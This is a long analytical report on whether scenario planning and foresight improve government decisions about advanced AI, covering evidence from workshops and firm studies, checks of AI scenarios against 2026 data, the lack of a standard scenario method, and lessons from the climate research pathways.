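| US Department of Transportation | How to fund 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | The share choosing the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

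Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) report in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* that average confidence hardly changed, but individual answers did. In Washington State, confidence fell from the highest level in 51 cases and rose to it in 50. They conclude that using several scenarios is not necessarily an antidote to overconfidence. Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) still call the evidence "mixed" on whether scenario planning counters tunnel vision and anchoring (staying too close to one's starting assumption).

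### Do scenarios change decisions?

The workshops are better evidence that scenarios change what experts recommend. In Washington State, recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249 out of 343, or from 80 to 73 per cent. At the port, the experts changed 288 of 404 answers after working with a single scenario, and the direction of the changes depended on the scenario's content. Overall, 47 per cent of the changed answers became more favourable to the investment and 53 per cent became less favourable. The more favourable share was 63 per cent when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and the less favourable share was 69 per cent when the group had found it wasteful.

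Some of the changes would probably have happened without scenarios. People who answer a question twice often give slightly different answers, and Phadnis and colleagues had no control group to measure how often. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and Washington State's had four, so the port's recorded more small differences, which may be why more of its answers changed. Random inconsistency would also produce about as many rises in confidence as falls.

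It would not explain why the answers moved in the direction that suited each scenario, but the group discussion might. The experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful, so a persuasive colleague could have influenced both the vote and the questionnaire answers. The ministry can expect a workshop to shift opinions but should be careful about crediting the scenario alone.

If reading a single scenario leads experts to favour the options that suit it, the scenario's author has some power over the decision. Officials will probably come to favour the testing agency if they read only about runaway AI, and to doubt it if they read only about a stall. Showing them several scenarios is a sensible precaution, even if it doesn't make them any less confident.

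Experts were least likely to change the answers they were most confident in. In both Washington State and the port, about 36 per cent of the highest-confidence answers changed after one scenario. In Washington State, almost 70 per cent of the answers given with less confidence changed. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty cannot become more favourable. But a minister who has publicly promised a testing agency may well be the person whose mind a scenario is least likely to change.

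At the federal workshop, the experts chose among four ways of funding infrastructure, from paying for specific projects immediately to setting money aside for a general category. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the least flexible option lost 53 of its 229 choices. Phadnis and colleagues treat this as statistically significant, but their test assumes 351 independent answers, and the answers came from 27 people who each answered 13 questions. Four people switching from the least flexible option on every question would account for 52 of the 53 lost choices. The questionnaire also told the experts which options were more flexible, so after a day spent discussing uncertainty they could guess which answer the organisers might welcome.

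The flexible choice is not always right, either. The American Society of Civil Engineers had graded the country's roads as poor, and a state whose bridges need repair in every scenario gains little by keeping its options open. This may be why half of the answers still favoured the least flexible option after the workshop.

All of these were recommendations, and the experts would not be held responsible for the results. Most of the evidence on decisions that organisations carried out is anecdotal. Phadnis and colleagues give two examples. In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain with more than 3,500 American shops, after a scenario called "Brave New World" had convinced its managers that they needed retail locations. A credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron survived Enron's collapse that year because scenarios in which it could not rely on Enron had led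 it to reduce its dependence. Both stories are plausible, but people tend to retell cases that ended well, and a company that sold a good business because of a frightening scenario would have little reason to publicise it.

### Do the changed decisions turn out better?

A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits. Phadnis and colleagues note that the study's design cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that successful firms have more time and money for scenario planning.

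Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring foresight first and performance seven years later. In autumn 2008 they sent a questionnaire to 467 large European firms, and 83 gave usable answers. Rohrbeck and Kum rated how developed each firm's foresight was and how much foresight the firm needed, given how complex and volatile its environment was. They called a firm "vigilant" if the two matched and "neurotic" if it did more foresight than it needed. Firms that did too little were "vulnerable" or, in the worst cases, "in danger". In 2015 they could find profit figures for 70 of the firms and stock market values for 42.

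| Result in 2015 | Vigilant firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most profitable fifth in each industry | 63% | 37% |
| Share of the least profitable fifth in each industry | 24% | 76% |
| Moved up to a better performance group since 2008 | 40% | 9% |
| Average profitability | 16% | About 9–10% |

The vigilant firms' market value had grown by 75 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for the whole sample. The World Economic Forum describes the study as measuring foresight's "impact" on performance, but the study's design cannot show that foresight caused the difference.

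The groups were small. Rohrbeck and Kum report that only one vigilant firm, or 5 per cent, moved down, so the comparison included about 20 vigilant firms, and the 40 per cent that moved up were about eight. Instead of using a statistical test, they counted any difference above 15 percentage points as significant. If two groups of 20 firms both had a true rate of 40 per cent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four. The gap between 40 and 9 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance, but that doesn't show what caused it.

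Foresight may have caused the vigilant firms' rise, but there are other possible causes. In Rohrbeck and Kum's 2008 data, the best performers were less well prepared on average than the worst, so the vigilant group probably began with more firms that had room to rise. Firms at an extreme tend to drift back towards the average whatever they do, which could explain part of the rise, but not why vigilant firms ended up over-represented at the top. Better management could explain that, if managers who were already turning a company around also invested in foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend that later studies use larger samples and control for past performance, research spending and ownership.

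Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with scenarios. The questionnaire covers scanning for new technologies, internal and external networks, incentives and company culture, but none of its published items is about whether the firm writes scenarios. The study also doesn't support the idea that more foresight is always better. None of the neurotic firms was among the most profitable in its industry, and their market value fell by 6 per cent on average. However, if neurotic firms were as common among the listed firms as in the full sample, that average comes from about seven companies.

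Larger studies of government decisions would be hard to run. Suppose foresight raised the share of policy decisions that turn out well from 50 to 60 per cent, a large benefit. A researcher would need nearly 400 decisions made with foresight and nearly 400 similar ones made without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual significance level. No government makes that many comparable decisions about advanced AI, and people would also have to agree on which ones had turned out well.

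### How far the results apply to governments

Officials, like the students in the experiments, probably find detailed stories persuasive, so they may overrate the futures they have just read about. The size of any change in confidence is much less likely to carry over, because it differed even between two groups of students, and transport experts showed no such change.

Those transport workshops are the closest match because public agencies hosted them and government planners took part. But the experts knew what a port or railway does and only had to judge how useful it would be in different circumstances. The ministry's officials have never seen an agency for testing advanced AI, so they would have to guess how it would work as well as whether the country will need it. Phadnis and colleagues also studied a one-day exercise and gave the last questionnaire at most a week later. Parliament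 may spend two years on the ministry's law, and nobody knows whether a workshop's effect lasts that long.

The findings on company performance are the hardest to apply to government. A firm can leave a market, and its profits give a rough measure of success. A ministry has to weigh safety against cost and freedom, and its ministers may leave office before the effects of their decisions are known.

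Direct evidence on public foresight is weaker still. In a 2023 paper for the European Commission that gives her own views, not the Commission's, Daheim says that any knowledge of its impact comes from self-assessments and qualitative reviews rather than robust scientific evaluation. She describes an OECD survey of 14 foresight exercises and 13 organisations, based mainly on publicly available information, that found several kinds of influence, including contributions to national plans and research funding programmes. She also cites a 2013 review in which Jennifer Harper called the evidence for effects on innovation and policy limited.

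Harper divides the effects of foresight into immediate (such as new networks of researchers), intermediate (such as new research programmes) and long-term (such as a more competitive economy). She gives the example of Luxembourg, which set up new research programmes after a foresight exercise. It is easy to confirm that the programmes exist, but harder to find out whether Luxembourg would have created them without the exercise, and the people who ran it are not the best judges of that.

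The ministry could produce better evidence than this with little extra work. Before the workshop, each official would write down which version of the law they preferred, why, and how confident they were. Half of them, picked at random, would then work with scenarios while the others spent the same time on an ordinary expert briefing. Comparing the two groups afterwards, and again a year later, would show whether the scenarios had changed the officials' choices or their reasons.

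The ministry could also have an outsider check whether the law itself improved. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules for his test of university policies before he scored any of the 75 cases. The outsider could score the draft law in the same way before and after the workshop. The scenarios would need to be ones the workshop had not discussed, because officials might have fixed only the problems they were shown.

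### Checking AI scenarios against 2026

For AI, the most tempting check is to compare published scenarios with events. The Centre for Future Generations set measurable thresholds, two of which are already worth checking.

The centre defined quick uptake of AI as more than a billion people using it every week. OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026, which is above that threshold. But uptake is weak evidence of which scenario the world is approaching, because a billion people could be using AI every week shortly before progress either stalls or takes off. The centre left uptake out of its nine core factors because the number of users depends on other things, such as how capable AI systems are and how hard developers compete.

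The threshold for automated AI research, a threefold speed-up, matters more because it separates the slow scenarios from the fast ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained speed-up of even twofold. Lifland and colleagues later calculated a factor of 1.7, which is also well short of three.

On this evidence, AI is not yet speeding up research threefold in practice. However, the threshold concerns what AI agents could do, and a company might hold back capable agents for safety reasons or lack the computing power to run them. Observing a threefold speed-up is therefore enough to answer "yes", but observing a smaller one does not make "no" certain. The factor also has no deadline, and some of the centre's stories run to 2032, so a "no" in 2026 is compatible with Take-off a few years later.

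How much an observation should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is in one future than in another:

odds of fast progress afterwards = odds before × P(observation given fast progress) / P(observation given slow progress)

A threshold that the world has not reached can be more informative than one it has. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an official thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. She also thinks that a billion weekly users by 2026 had a 95 per cent chance if progress is fast and a 90 per cent chance if it is slow. Learning that this threshold has been passed raises her probability of fast progress only from 50 to 51 per cent. If she thinks that the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up had a 60 per cent chance in the fast case and a 95 per cent chance in the slow one, learning of that lack would, on its own, lower her probability of fast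 progress from 50 to 39 per cent.

Dated estimates are better for checking, though they may take years to become useful. The centre estimated the computing power of each year's largest training run, starting from about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for 2024. Its initial growth rates range from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 times in Take-off, so after one year the slowest and fastest scenarios differ by a factor of only 1.4. Outsiders often have to estimate a training run's size, and a modest error could hide that difference. The centre also lowers the growth rate over time, multiplying it by 0.7 in Plateau and 0.9 in Take-off. If these reductions apply every year, the gap grows to a factor of about 2.5 after two years and nearly 6 after three.

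A fair check of the scenarios counts only what happened after they were finished. The centre's team kept revising them until April 2025, and it changed one ending of Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. The strong Chinese models in that ending are therefore not evidence of foresight, because the team already knew about them.

A set of scenarios also has more chances to be right than a single storyline such as AI 2027, whose authors grade how closely events follow it. The centre's set has ten endings. If someone tossed a coin to fill in three yes/no factors for each ending, at least one ending would match events on all three about 74 per cent of the time. With nine factors, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. A match on a few factors is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a set can still be good if none of its endings matches on all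 nine.

Scenarios can still be useful when none of them matches what happens. If freely available models turn out to be both powerful and safe, and none of the ten endings includes such a world, officials learn that they have never tested their policies against their actual situation, and they can then write the missing scenario.

A set of scenarios can match later events exactly without improving anyone's decisions. Shell's planners described an oil supply disruption before it happened, but by Wack's account most of the company's critical decision centres were slow to act on the scenarios. Showing that a set of AI scenarios helped would require identifying a decision that officials made differently because of it, then working out what would have happened if they had not.

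## Why there is no standard method

A ministry that asks for "scenarios" could receive a set of five futures, a single story with dated events or a two-hour game with officials. Anyone who wants to measure whether AI scenarios help must therefore first choose which kind to study.

The Centre for Future Generations regards the lack of a standard method as normal. It cites a 2020 literature review by Neels for the view that foresight on technology governance still lacks standardised frameworks. In the Centre's view, people often design such work to support a decision and care less about following one declared procedure whose steps others could repeat and check. The Centre has a stake in this claim, because the claim supports its own choice to blend several methods.

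Daheim takes a ranking of methods from the same review, in which Neels examined 37 papers from 2015 to 2020 on foresight for technology policy. Scenario planning was the most common method, followed by expert surveys, the Delphi method, trend analysis and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). Government units seldom publish journal articles about the workshops they run for ministers, and Daheim cautions that the review, which covers only academic papers, probably doesn't fully reflect current practice.

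### How much variety there is

There is also less agreement on "scenario planning" than there seems to be, because the term covers so many procedures. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) sorts the techniques it identifies into eight categories with 23 variations, but elsewhere puts the count at more than two dozen. *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight* (Hines, 2025) gives the figure once as 23 and once as 26.

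Lists of foresight methods in general have grown too, from 16 entries in a 1978 handbook to 33 in a 2009 collection and 140 in a recent guide. Hines thinks much of this is padding. He cuts the 33 to 16 by removing general perspectives, variants of other methods and techniques that he considers outside foresight. One of those he removes is robust decision making, which might be the most useful method on the list for a ministry that wants to stress-test a draft law. He also compares four compilations and finds 71 different entries, of which ten appear in all four and 43 in only one. So there is a small common core, along with many methods that few people seem to use.

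Scholars call the lack of a standard method "methodological chaos". Bradfield, Wright and colleagues repeat the phrase in *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning* (2005) and credit it to a 2001 article by Martelli. It also appears in the title of a 2025 book chapter, *Sorting out the "methodological chaos"*. But frequent repetition is poor evidence that the chaos is real. Spaniol and Rowland point out in *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (2018) that authors cite the chaos to justify new classifications of methods, and that each new classification adds to the chaos it was meant to reduce.

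Bishop and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. They say the two-by-two matrix is so dominant that most practitioners do not know it is one technique among many. Both complaints can be true if consultants keep using the matrix while scholars invent new techniques.

The figures for AI policy are less reliable. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, looked for eight foresight methods in national AI strategies. They report expert panels in 80 per cent of the strategies, horizon scanning in 65 per cent and scenarios in 55 per cent. They describe the sample as 15 to 20 strategies published between 2017 and 2025, but their table lists 20 countries and no document later than September 2021. Their results therefore describe AI policy before ChatGPT. They also counted a method when a document appeared to use it without naming it, so the figures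 depend heavily on their judgement.

The percentages add up to 365, so if they are roughly right, the average strategy used between three and four of the eight methods. This is consistent with what Cuhls and colleagues observe, that most foresight processes combine methods. A standard for AI would therefore have to cover combinations, which is harder than choosing one technique.

### Testing the proposed causes

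People have offered at least six explanations for the lack of a standard. Each implies something that one can check.

#### Separate origins

The early schools of foresight had different aims, and those differences have lasted. The tradition that grew out of Shell's work judges scenarios by their plausibility, *la prospective* starts from preferred futures, and a third school works with probable ones. If these origins were the main obstacle to a standard method, we would expect the schools to have stayed separate, and newcomers with no school to defend to agree more easily.

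The separate origins of scenario methods explain why there are so many to choose from, but not why none has become standard. The older schools learned from each other. Wack trained in the French school before he worked on Shell's scenarios, and Godet's French software includes a form of cross-impact analysis, which Americans devised. AI scenario writers are newcomers who know each other well. The Centre for Future Generations consulted people from RAND, the AI Futures Project, Convergence Analysis and the Canadian think tank behind the Ottawa exercise, as well as Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's capability paths. Several of these groups also had contact through the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group whose members criticise one another's drafts. They still produced very different kinds of scenario.

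#### Inconsistent terms

Daheim notes that foresight lacks consistent terminology. A RAND author made a similar complaint in 1968, warning that many notions of what a scenario is were "floating around". If confusion over words were the reason there is no standard method, researchers should disagree about what a scenario is, and those who agree should use similar methods.

In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tested the first of these by collecting more than 400 full and partial definitions. They found a shared core, in which scenarios are plausible stories about the future and its external forces, prepared systematically in sets of meaningful alternatives. They concluded that scholars should stop claiming to be confused. But the definitions came mainly from the Shell tradition, so Spaniol and Rowland may have measured agreement within one school. *AI 2027* fits the shared core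 badly because it is a single storyline with two endings. Chermack (2019) continued the debate in the same journal with *Response to Spaniol and Rowland*, which addressed their claims about definitions, theory and methods.

Even with a common vocabulary, teams could use the same name for different procedures. The British government and the Centre for Future Generations both used morphological analysis, but one chose its final scenarios with the help of an expert vote and the other by discussion within the team.

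#### Work tailored to clients

Bishop and colleagues attribute the lack of a standard method to the field's success. They write that enterprising practitioners develop methods to suit their clients, and after a while "the growth becomes chaotic". Clients do have different questions, as a health ministry and an oil company would, but if their needs drove the variety, the choice of method should depend on the question.

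Popper (2008), in *How are foresight methods selected?*, found that intuition, insight, impulsiveness and sometimes inexperience or irresponsibility had dominated the choice of methods. Hines sees no difference in method between foresight for companies and for other organisations. He suspects that some of the many named varieties, such as "adaptive" and "transformative" foresight, are partly branding. A consultant with their own method can sell something that competitors don't offer.

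Other professions serve very different clients and still follow standards. Auditors apply the same rules to a bank and a bakery because lenders, investors and tax offices need to compare accounts, and because the law often requires it. Hardly anyone has needed to compare two sets of scenarios. A minister will see one set and never learn what another team would have written. If tailoring scenarios to each client helps explain the lack of a standard method, it is mostly because clients have had no reason to object.

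#### Craft knowledge

The field's most admired scenarios came from people who could not say how they made them. Hines cites Chermack's account that Shell's planners had no manual or matrix in the early 1970s, and that Wack said he could not really articulate what he did. Universities have done little to fill the gap. Hines counted fewer than a dozen graduate programmes in foresight worldwide. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* cites Bradfield's explanation that scenarios became popular for practical reasons, which left their theory underdeveloped.

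This explanation would fail if someone wrote the craft down and others could follow it, which has happened to some extent. In 1991 Peter Schwartz described the two-by-two matrix in the appendix to a book, and training programmes and university courses adopted it. In 2017 the Association of Professional Futurists published a model of the profession's skills, which divides the work into six stages: framing, scanning, futuring, visioning, designing and adapting. Hines sees the model as evidence that futurists agree more than people believe, although much of it came from his own earlier work.

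But written steps leave the difficult choices open. Hines's table lists dozens of techniques under "futuring" alone. Two teams that follow Schwartz's appendix exactly can pick different axes and produce eight scenarios that have nothing in common. The craft explanation therefore holds in a narrower form. Practitioners have written down the order of the work, but not how to judge which uncertainties matter or which combinations to drop, and those judgements determine most of the result.

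#### Weak feedback

Scenario teams rarely learn whether their method helped, so they have little basis for rejecting bad methods. A weather service that changes its model can compare thousands of forecasts with the actual weather within months, and drop the new model if it does worse. Spaniol and Rowland argue in *The Scenario Planning Paradox* that if the field's methods really are in chaos, the remedy is far more testing, so that researchers can discard some of them.

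Comparing all 23 techniques would take a lot of testing, because they form 253 pairs. Detecting a ten-point improvement takes nearly 400 decisions. If each technique needed that many, testing them all would take about 9,000 decisions, and more if the techniques differ by less than ten points.

Weak feedback explains why nobody can show that one procedure is best, but not why people haven't simply agreed on one, as they agree on which side of the road to drive. Standards can spread without evidence that they work. The matrix became the default in much of the field because it was easy to teach and its results were easy to remember.

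#### The speed of AI

The Centre for Future Generations argues that rapid progress, AI that helps improve AI, and the lack of good historical comparisons make traditional foresight harder. It found that the trajectories it was projecting could change substantially in even one or two months.

The speed of AI progress cannot be the original reason there is no standard method, because the complaints are much older than the current AI boom. The line about scenarios causing "so much confusion" comes from a 1991 article by Khakee on planning in a Swedish city, a subject that changes slowly. Speed might favour a standard, since a team with only three months would save time by following an existing procedure. Rapid progress does damage the content of scenarios. A list of steps written in 2024 is still usable in 2026, but a 2024 estimate of what AI can do may not be.

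Of the six causes, weak feedback has the best support. Another cause, which emerged from the comparison with auditors, is as well supported: few people who use scenarios need them to be comparable, though climate researchers did.

### How climate researchers came to share scenarios

Nobody can check a projection for 2100 any sooner than a long-range scenario for AI, yet climate researchers around the world use the same set. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines of how societies might develop during this century. They differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a changing climate:

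| Pathway | Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Cooperation and sustainable growth | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Past trends continue | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Rivalry between regions | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4 | Growing inequality | Easier | Harder |
| SSP5 | Rapid growth based on fossil fuels | Harder | Easier |

This set of scenarios is a two-by-two matrix with a fifth scenario in the middle. Its axes describe how difficult policy would be, which suits users who want to test policies.

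Specialists then turned each storyline into numbers. In SSP3, for example, countries turn inward and invest little in education. Demographers estimated the effects on births, deaths and migration in each country and projected a world population of over 12 billion in 2100, compared with about 7 billion in SSP1. Economists added projections of national income. Other teams used large computer models of energy, land use and the economy to calculate baseline emissions, assuming no new climate policy. In further runs, they added policies such as a carbon price until the warming effect of greenhouse gases in 2100 fell to a chosen level. Climate modellers used the emissions to simulate temperature and rainfall.

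A researcher who studies floods can therefore take the rainfall from a climate model and the number of people in a river valley from the population projections, and both will describe the same future. The models also help rule out some combinations of assumptions, which AI scenario teams do by discussion. For example, no team's model could reach the lowest levels of warming under SSP3, so that combination was excluded.

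Researchers developed the pathways, although the Centre for Future Generations, which took them as one of its models, describes them as the work of the IPCC. The IPCC decided in 2006 to stop commissioning scenarios and leave the task to researchers, and it later used the pathways in its sixth assessment. The modelling teams founded a consortium in 2007. They agreed on a common format for their results and put them in a public database, and the main papers on the pathways appeared in 2017. The process took about a decade, even though it built on large existing models.

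### What AI lacks

AI has a partial counterpart to most of what the climate researchers had. The missing parts differ in how easily anyone could supply them.

Of the things a standard method needs, an institution that gives researchers a reason to make their studies comparable would be the easiest to create. The IPCC reviews climate research every few years and can only do so well if the studies are comparable, which gave climate modellers a reason to cooperate. The International AI Safety Report also reviews research for governments, but studies don't have to use common scenarios to be included. The AI Scenarios Network is a place to exchange criticism and has no authority to settle disagreements. A group of governments could change this by announcing that they will consider only studies that use a common baseline.

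Climate research also has a unit that connects one specialist's work to the next. A storyline's assumptions about trade or diets affect the climate through emissions, and modellers can express the combined warming effect of those emissions in watts per square metre. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model, but the Centre for Future Generations warns that this is not directly correlated with growth in capability. In its gradual scenarios, training runs may be about as large as in its faster ones but bring smaller gains. Two teams could therefore agree on the computing power available in 2030 and still disagree about whether AI would be able to run a laboratory.

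Models are harder to supply. The Centre considered many indicators for its scenarios and chose two for its first edition, the largest training run and the automation of AI research. It has no figures for employment or income by country, which a finance ministry would need. The climate teams could calculate such figures from decades of data on population and energy use.

The lack of slow-moving quantities in AI may be impossible to fix. Most of the people who will be adults in 2040 are already alive, so a population projection stays useful for years. By contrast, the British government replaced its first AI scenarios 14 months after publishing them. If a process began now and took as long as the climate pathways did, it would finish in about 2037, several years after the last events in the Centre's stories.

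An AI baseline would therefore have to cover less than the climate pathways and be updated more often. It might consist of three or four paths for AI capability, an agreed way to measure progress along them, and a date for the next revision. The OECD's four paths already come close to this. Teams could add their own assumptions about jobs, laws and war.

### Four kinds of standard

People who regret the lack of a standard method may want any of four things:

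| Kind of standard | What two teams would share | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | The same steps and rules for choosing | The two-by-two matrix |
| Common toolkit | A menu of methods with advice | The UK Futures Toolkit |
| Shared baseline | The same storylines and numbers | The climate pathways |
| Reporting rules | The same facts about how they worked | The climate modellers' data format |

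The climate pathways are a shared baseline, but they don't require anyone to use a particular procedure. The teams behind them used different computer models, which gave different emissions for the same storyline. The pathways are therefore not evidence that AI scenario writers should all follow the same steps.

Most official guidance takes the form of toolkits. The Government Office for Science published the Futures Toolkit, a collection of methods for civil servants, in 2017. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes methods for foresight and horizon scanning, with their strengths and limits. Such guides can introduce a ministry to backcasting, but they are less useful for deciding between backcasting and a Delphi survey. Hines says that no framework for choosing seems to be in widespread use. Ciarli, Coad and Rafols (2015) also reviewed 22 quantitative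 techniques for studying future technology and noted that it is often unclear how they differ or when each is appropriate.

The 2023 OECD paper by Monteiro and Dal Borgo provides a framework for organising foresight in government but leaves the choice of method open. The Centre for Future Generations cites an OECD working paper as saying that foresight typically combines collaborative and participatory methods, but this describes common practice and is not a rule. A British framework for building foresight into policymaking also leaves the choice of method open. It draws on case studies of eight countries, including Finland, Singapore and the United States, that the School of International Futures prepared for the Government Office for Science. The framework covers where to place a foresight team and how to keep one going, but two ministries that followed it could still produce scenarios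 that nobody could compare.

The British government's AI scenarios have a different aim. The Government Office for Science hopes that departments will use them as a common baseline. Without one, the health department might plan for AI that reads most X-rays by 2030, while the finance ministry forecasts tax revenue on the assumption that hardly any jobs change. Each plan may be sensible on its own, but the government cannot carry out both budgets because they assume conflicting futures.

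The scenarios are only partly suited to serving as a shared baseline. Two departments can take a score of 4 for labour displacement to mean different numbers of jobs. Departments also change which scenarios they use. The health department has left out the two slow scenarios, so if the finance ministry kept all five, the two would be planning for different ranges of futures. A baseline needs a rule about which parts its users may change. The capability trajectories in the annex would be a good candidate for the fixed part.

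Reporting rules get the least attention, though they would be the easiest to introduce. A team could keep its own method and disclose the factors it considered, the combinations it removed and why, who voted, when it stopped adding information, and what it changed after outside comments. The Centre for Future Generations voluntarily disclosed much of this, so outsiders can find the errors in its exclusion rules. The British team disclosed less in 2026, and outsiders cannot check how it chose its five scenarios.

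Climate modelling teams have made their results comparable without agreeing on a method or on what will happen. For the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, they submitted more than 2,000 emissions pathways in a common format. The IPCC could estimate the warming for about 1,200 of them, because the rest lacked information or failed basic checks.

### Is variety an advantage?

Spaniol and Rowland offer a second way out of their paradox, which is to see the abundance of methods as richness rather than failure. A good practical argument for this is that every method has blind spots, and different methods may have different ones. For example, the first British set had no scenario with strong global cooperation, but the Centre for Future Generations had a family of scenarios called Diplomacy. A ministry that used both sets would have covered the gap.

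An early standard could also make a mistake hard to correct. This happened in a mild form in climate research, where many studies treated a very high emissions scenario, which later became part of SSP5, as the expected outcome. In 2020 the researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that the scenario had become increasingly implausible. Because so many teams had used it, the misreading spread through a large body of research. With AI there is even less evidence about which scenarios should become standard.

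Using a variety of methods helps less if the differences are superficial. AI scenario writers rely on many of the same figures for computing power and AI progress, so scenarios built by different methods may all be wrong in the same direction.

Having many scenarios also makes it easier to pick ones that support a conclusion already reached. Suppose an official wants light regulation, and each published set of scenarios has a 30 per cent chance of making it look best. With five independent sets, the chance that at least one does so is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). The official can then cite that set and truthfully call it the work of respected experts. A standard procedure would make this harder, but the ministry could achieve that with a much smaller commitment, by naming the sets it will use before anyone tests the draft law against them and publishing the results for all of them.

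## Pragmatic decision support and methodological purity

Naming the sets in advance takes the ministry almost no time. Most other safeguards take longer, and people who build scenarios disagree about which ones to keep when time is short.

Methodological purity means following one declared procedure whose steps others could repeat and check. A pragmatic approach means choosing and mixing methods by what helps a particular decision-maker in the time available. The difference may not show until a deadline moves. Suppose the ministry is running a three-round Delphi survey and learns after the first round that Parliament will vote in a fortnight. A purist would either deliver after the vote or finish all three rounds on fewer topics, so the minister may have to vote without advice. A pragmatist would drop the remaining rounds and phone the five experts whose answers differed most. The minister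 would then get advice on time, but nobody could tell how much of it depended on which experts could be reached.

### Five virtues that can come apart

Purity combines at least five virtues: repeatable steps, declared assumptions, internal consistency, independent experts and freedom from the sponsor's wishes. A project can have some of them without the others. Three projects compare like this on the first four:

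| Virtue | Centre for Future Generations | AI 2027 | Polyscene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable steps | Partly: it published factors and rules, but chose clusters by discussion | No: the authors scrapped and rewrote drafts | Yes, given the same inputs |
| Declared assumptions | Yes, a list for each scenario | Yes, in research supplements | Yes, the program needs them to run |
| Internal consistency | The team checked combinations of factors, not the stories | The authors relied on judgement | The program checks the whole chain of events |
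| Independent experts | Outsiders commented, many from related projects | Hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and a forecasting group made separate estimates | For shipping, the researchers set the conditions and effects themselves |

Polyscene does best on repeatable steps and consistency, but repeating its Panama Canal run would produce the same scenarios, with the same railway missing. AI 2027 has no procedure that a second team could follow, but it states enough for people to grade its story. Calling either project "rigorous" or "unrigorous" hides this difference.

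Freedom from the sponsor's wishes is the hardest quality to check from outside. Sarma and colleagues describe the case of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Even if the problems were excellent, the arrangement gave people a reason to doubt the scores.

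Scenario teams have sponsors and aims too. In its funding appeal *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, the Centre for Future Generations says it wants to "build awareness and urgency" among European policymakers. Its set includes an AI winter, which counts in its favour because that scenario may not appeal to donors who want to fund urgency. The Europe 2031 storyline is less reassuring. *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, an article on the news site Science Business, describes it as an 18,000-word warning whose authors include investors. The description doesn't make clear whether any of them would profit from the building programme the storyline recommends.

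### The pragmatic argument

The case for pragmatism assumes that decisions will be made whether or not the research is finished, that scenarios are aids to thought, and that users ignore work that does not fit their problem. If these assumptions hold, a flawless study that arrives late or answers a different question is useless, and a team should choose methods that can answer the users' question in time.

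Ministers often have to decide before an ideal study could finish. Monteiro and Dal Borgo count poor timing among the barriers that keep governments from using foresight. The Centre likewise told donors that, at the start of its 2025–2029 term, the EU would set its agenda for years to come. However, a deadline determines only when a study is due, not which step to drop. A ministry that expects hurried requests can also do the slow work beforehand by keeping a list of factors and a panel of experts ready.

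Scenarios have a lower standard to meet if they are aids to thought. If a scenario about stalled progress leads an official to ask what the agency would do with nothing to test, that question is useful however the team arrived at the scenario. This defence fails once someone uses the same scenarios to measure how well policies perform. Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* tested over 40 policy options against its five scenarios and published the 20 that performed well in all of them. That result is only as good as the choice of scenarios. A sixth, with models that are both open and safe, might have removed some options from the list or made room for others.

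The claim that users ignore what does not fit has some support. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on how scenarios have fared, warns that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information or lack support from the people concerned. But a scenario can also fit too well. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Finnish food company Fazer first asked what it would do if sales volumes or margins fell sharply. These questions were about Fazer's own figures and did not stretch anyone's thinking. The discussion improved when the team asked what might change outside the company, such as the supply of a raw material. Users may need scenarios that bear on their decision but contradict their view of it.

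*Assessing the future*, a paper on foresight in product development, states the premise behind the argument for purity, which is that methods give good results only if people apply them correctly. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, also asks that foresight for policymakers rest on reliable, validated methods and transparent assumptions. But hardly anyone has validated a scenario method by showing that it improves decisions when people apply it correctly, so a team that follows one perfectly cannot promise policymakers a better law. It can promise the smaller benefit that other people will be able to find its mistakes.

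### Eight months of pragmatism

The Centre for Future Generations openly took a pragmatic approach. It calls its account of the work a "transparent record" of how it combined structured tools with expert judgement and practical constraints. It does not claim that others could replicate its method everywhere, and accepts that the approach may not suit other studies.

The project took a pragmatic approach, but it was not quick. The team began inviting experts in the summer of 2024, sent out a first draft in September, held structured feedback sessions in November and took further comments from January to April 2025. The scenarios took eight months to go from first draft to final version.

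The team says that it used "elements" of the Delphi method, but its experts commented on drafts in writing and debated them online instead of answering anonymously in rounds. The loudest or most senior person could therefore have had more influence, and outsiders have no group result to examine. However, this approach also gave the team ideas that a questionnaire might have missed. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Experts suggested that rival states might instead settle into a long standoff, a possibility that a survey asking only for the probability of war would not have raised, and the team wrote both endings.

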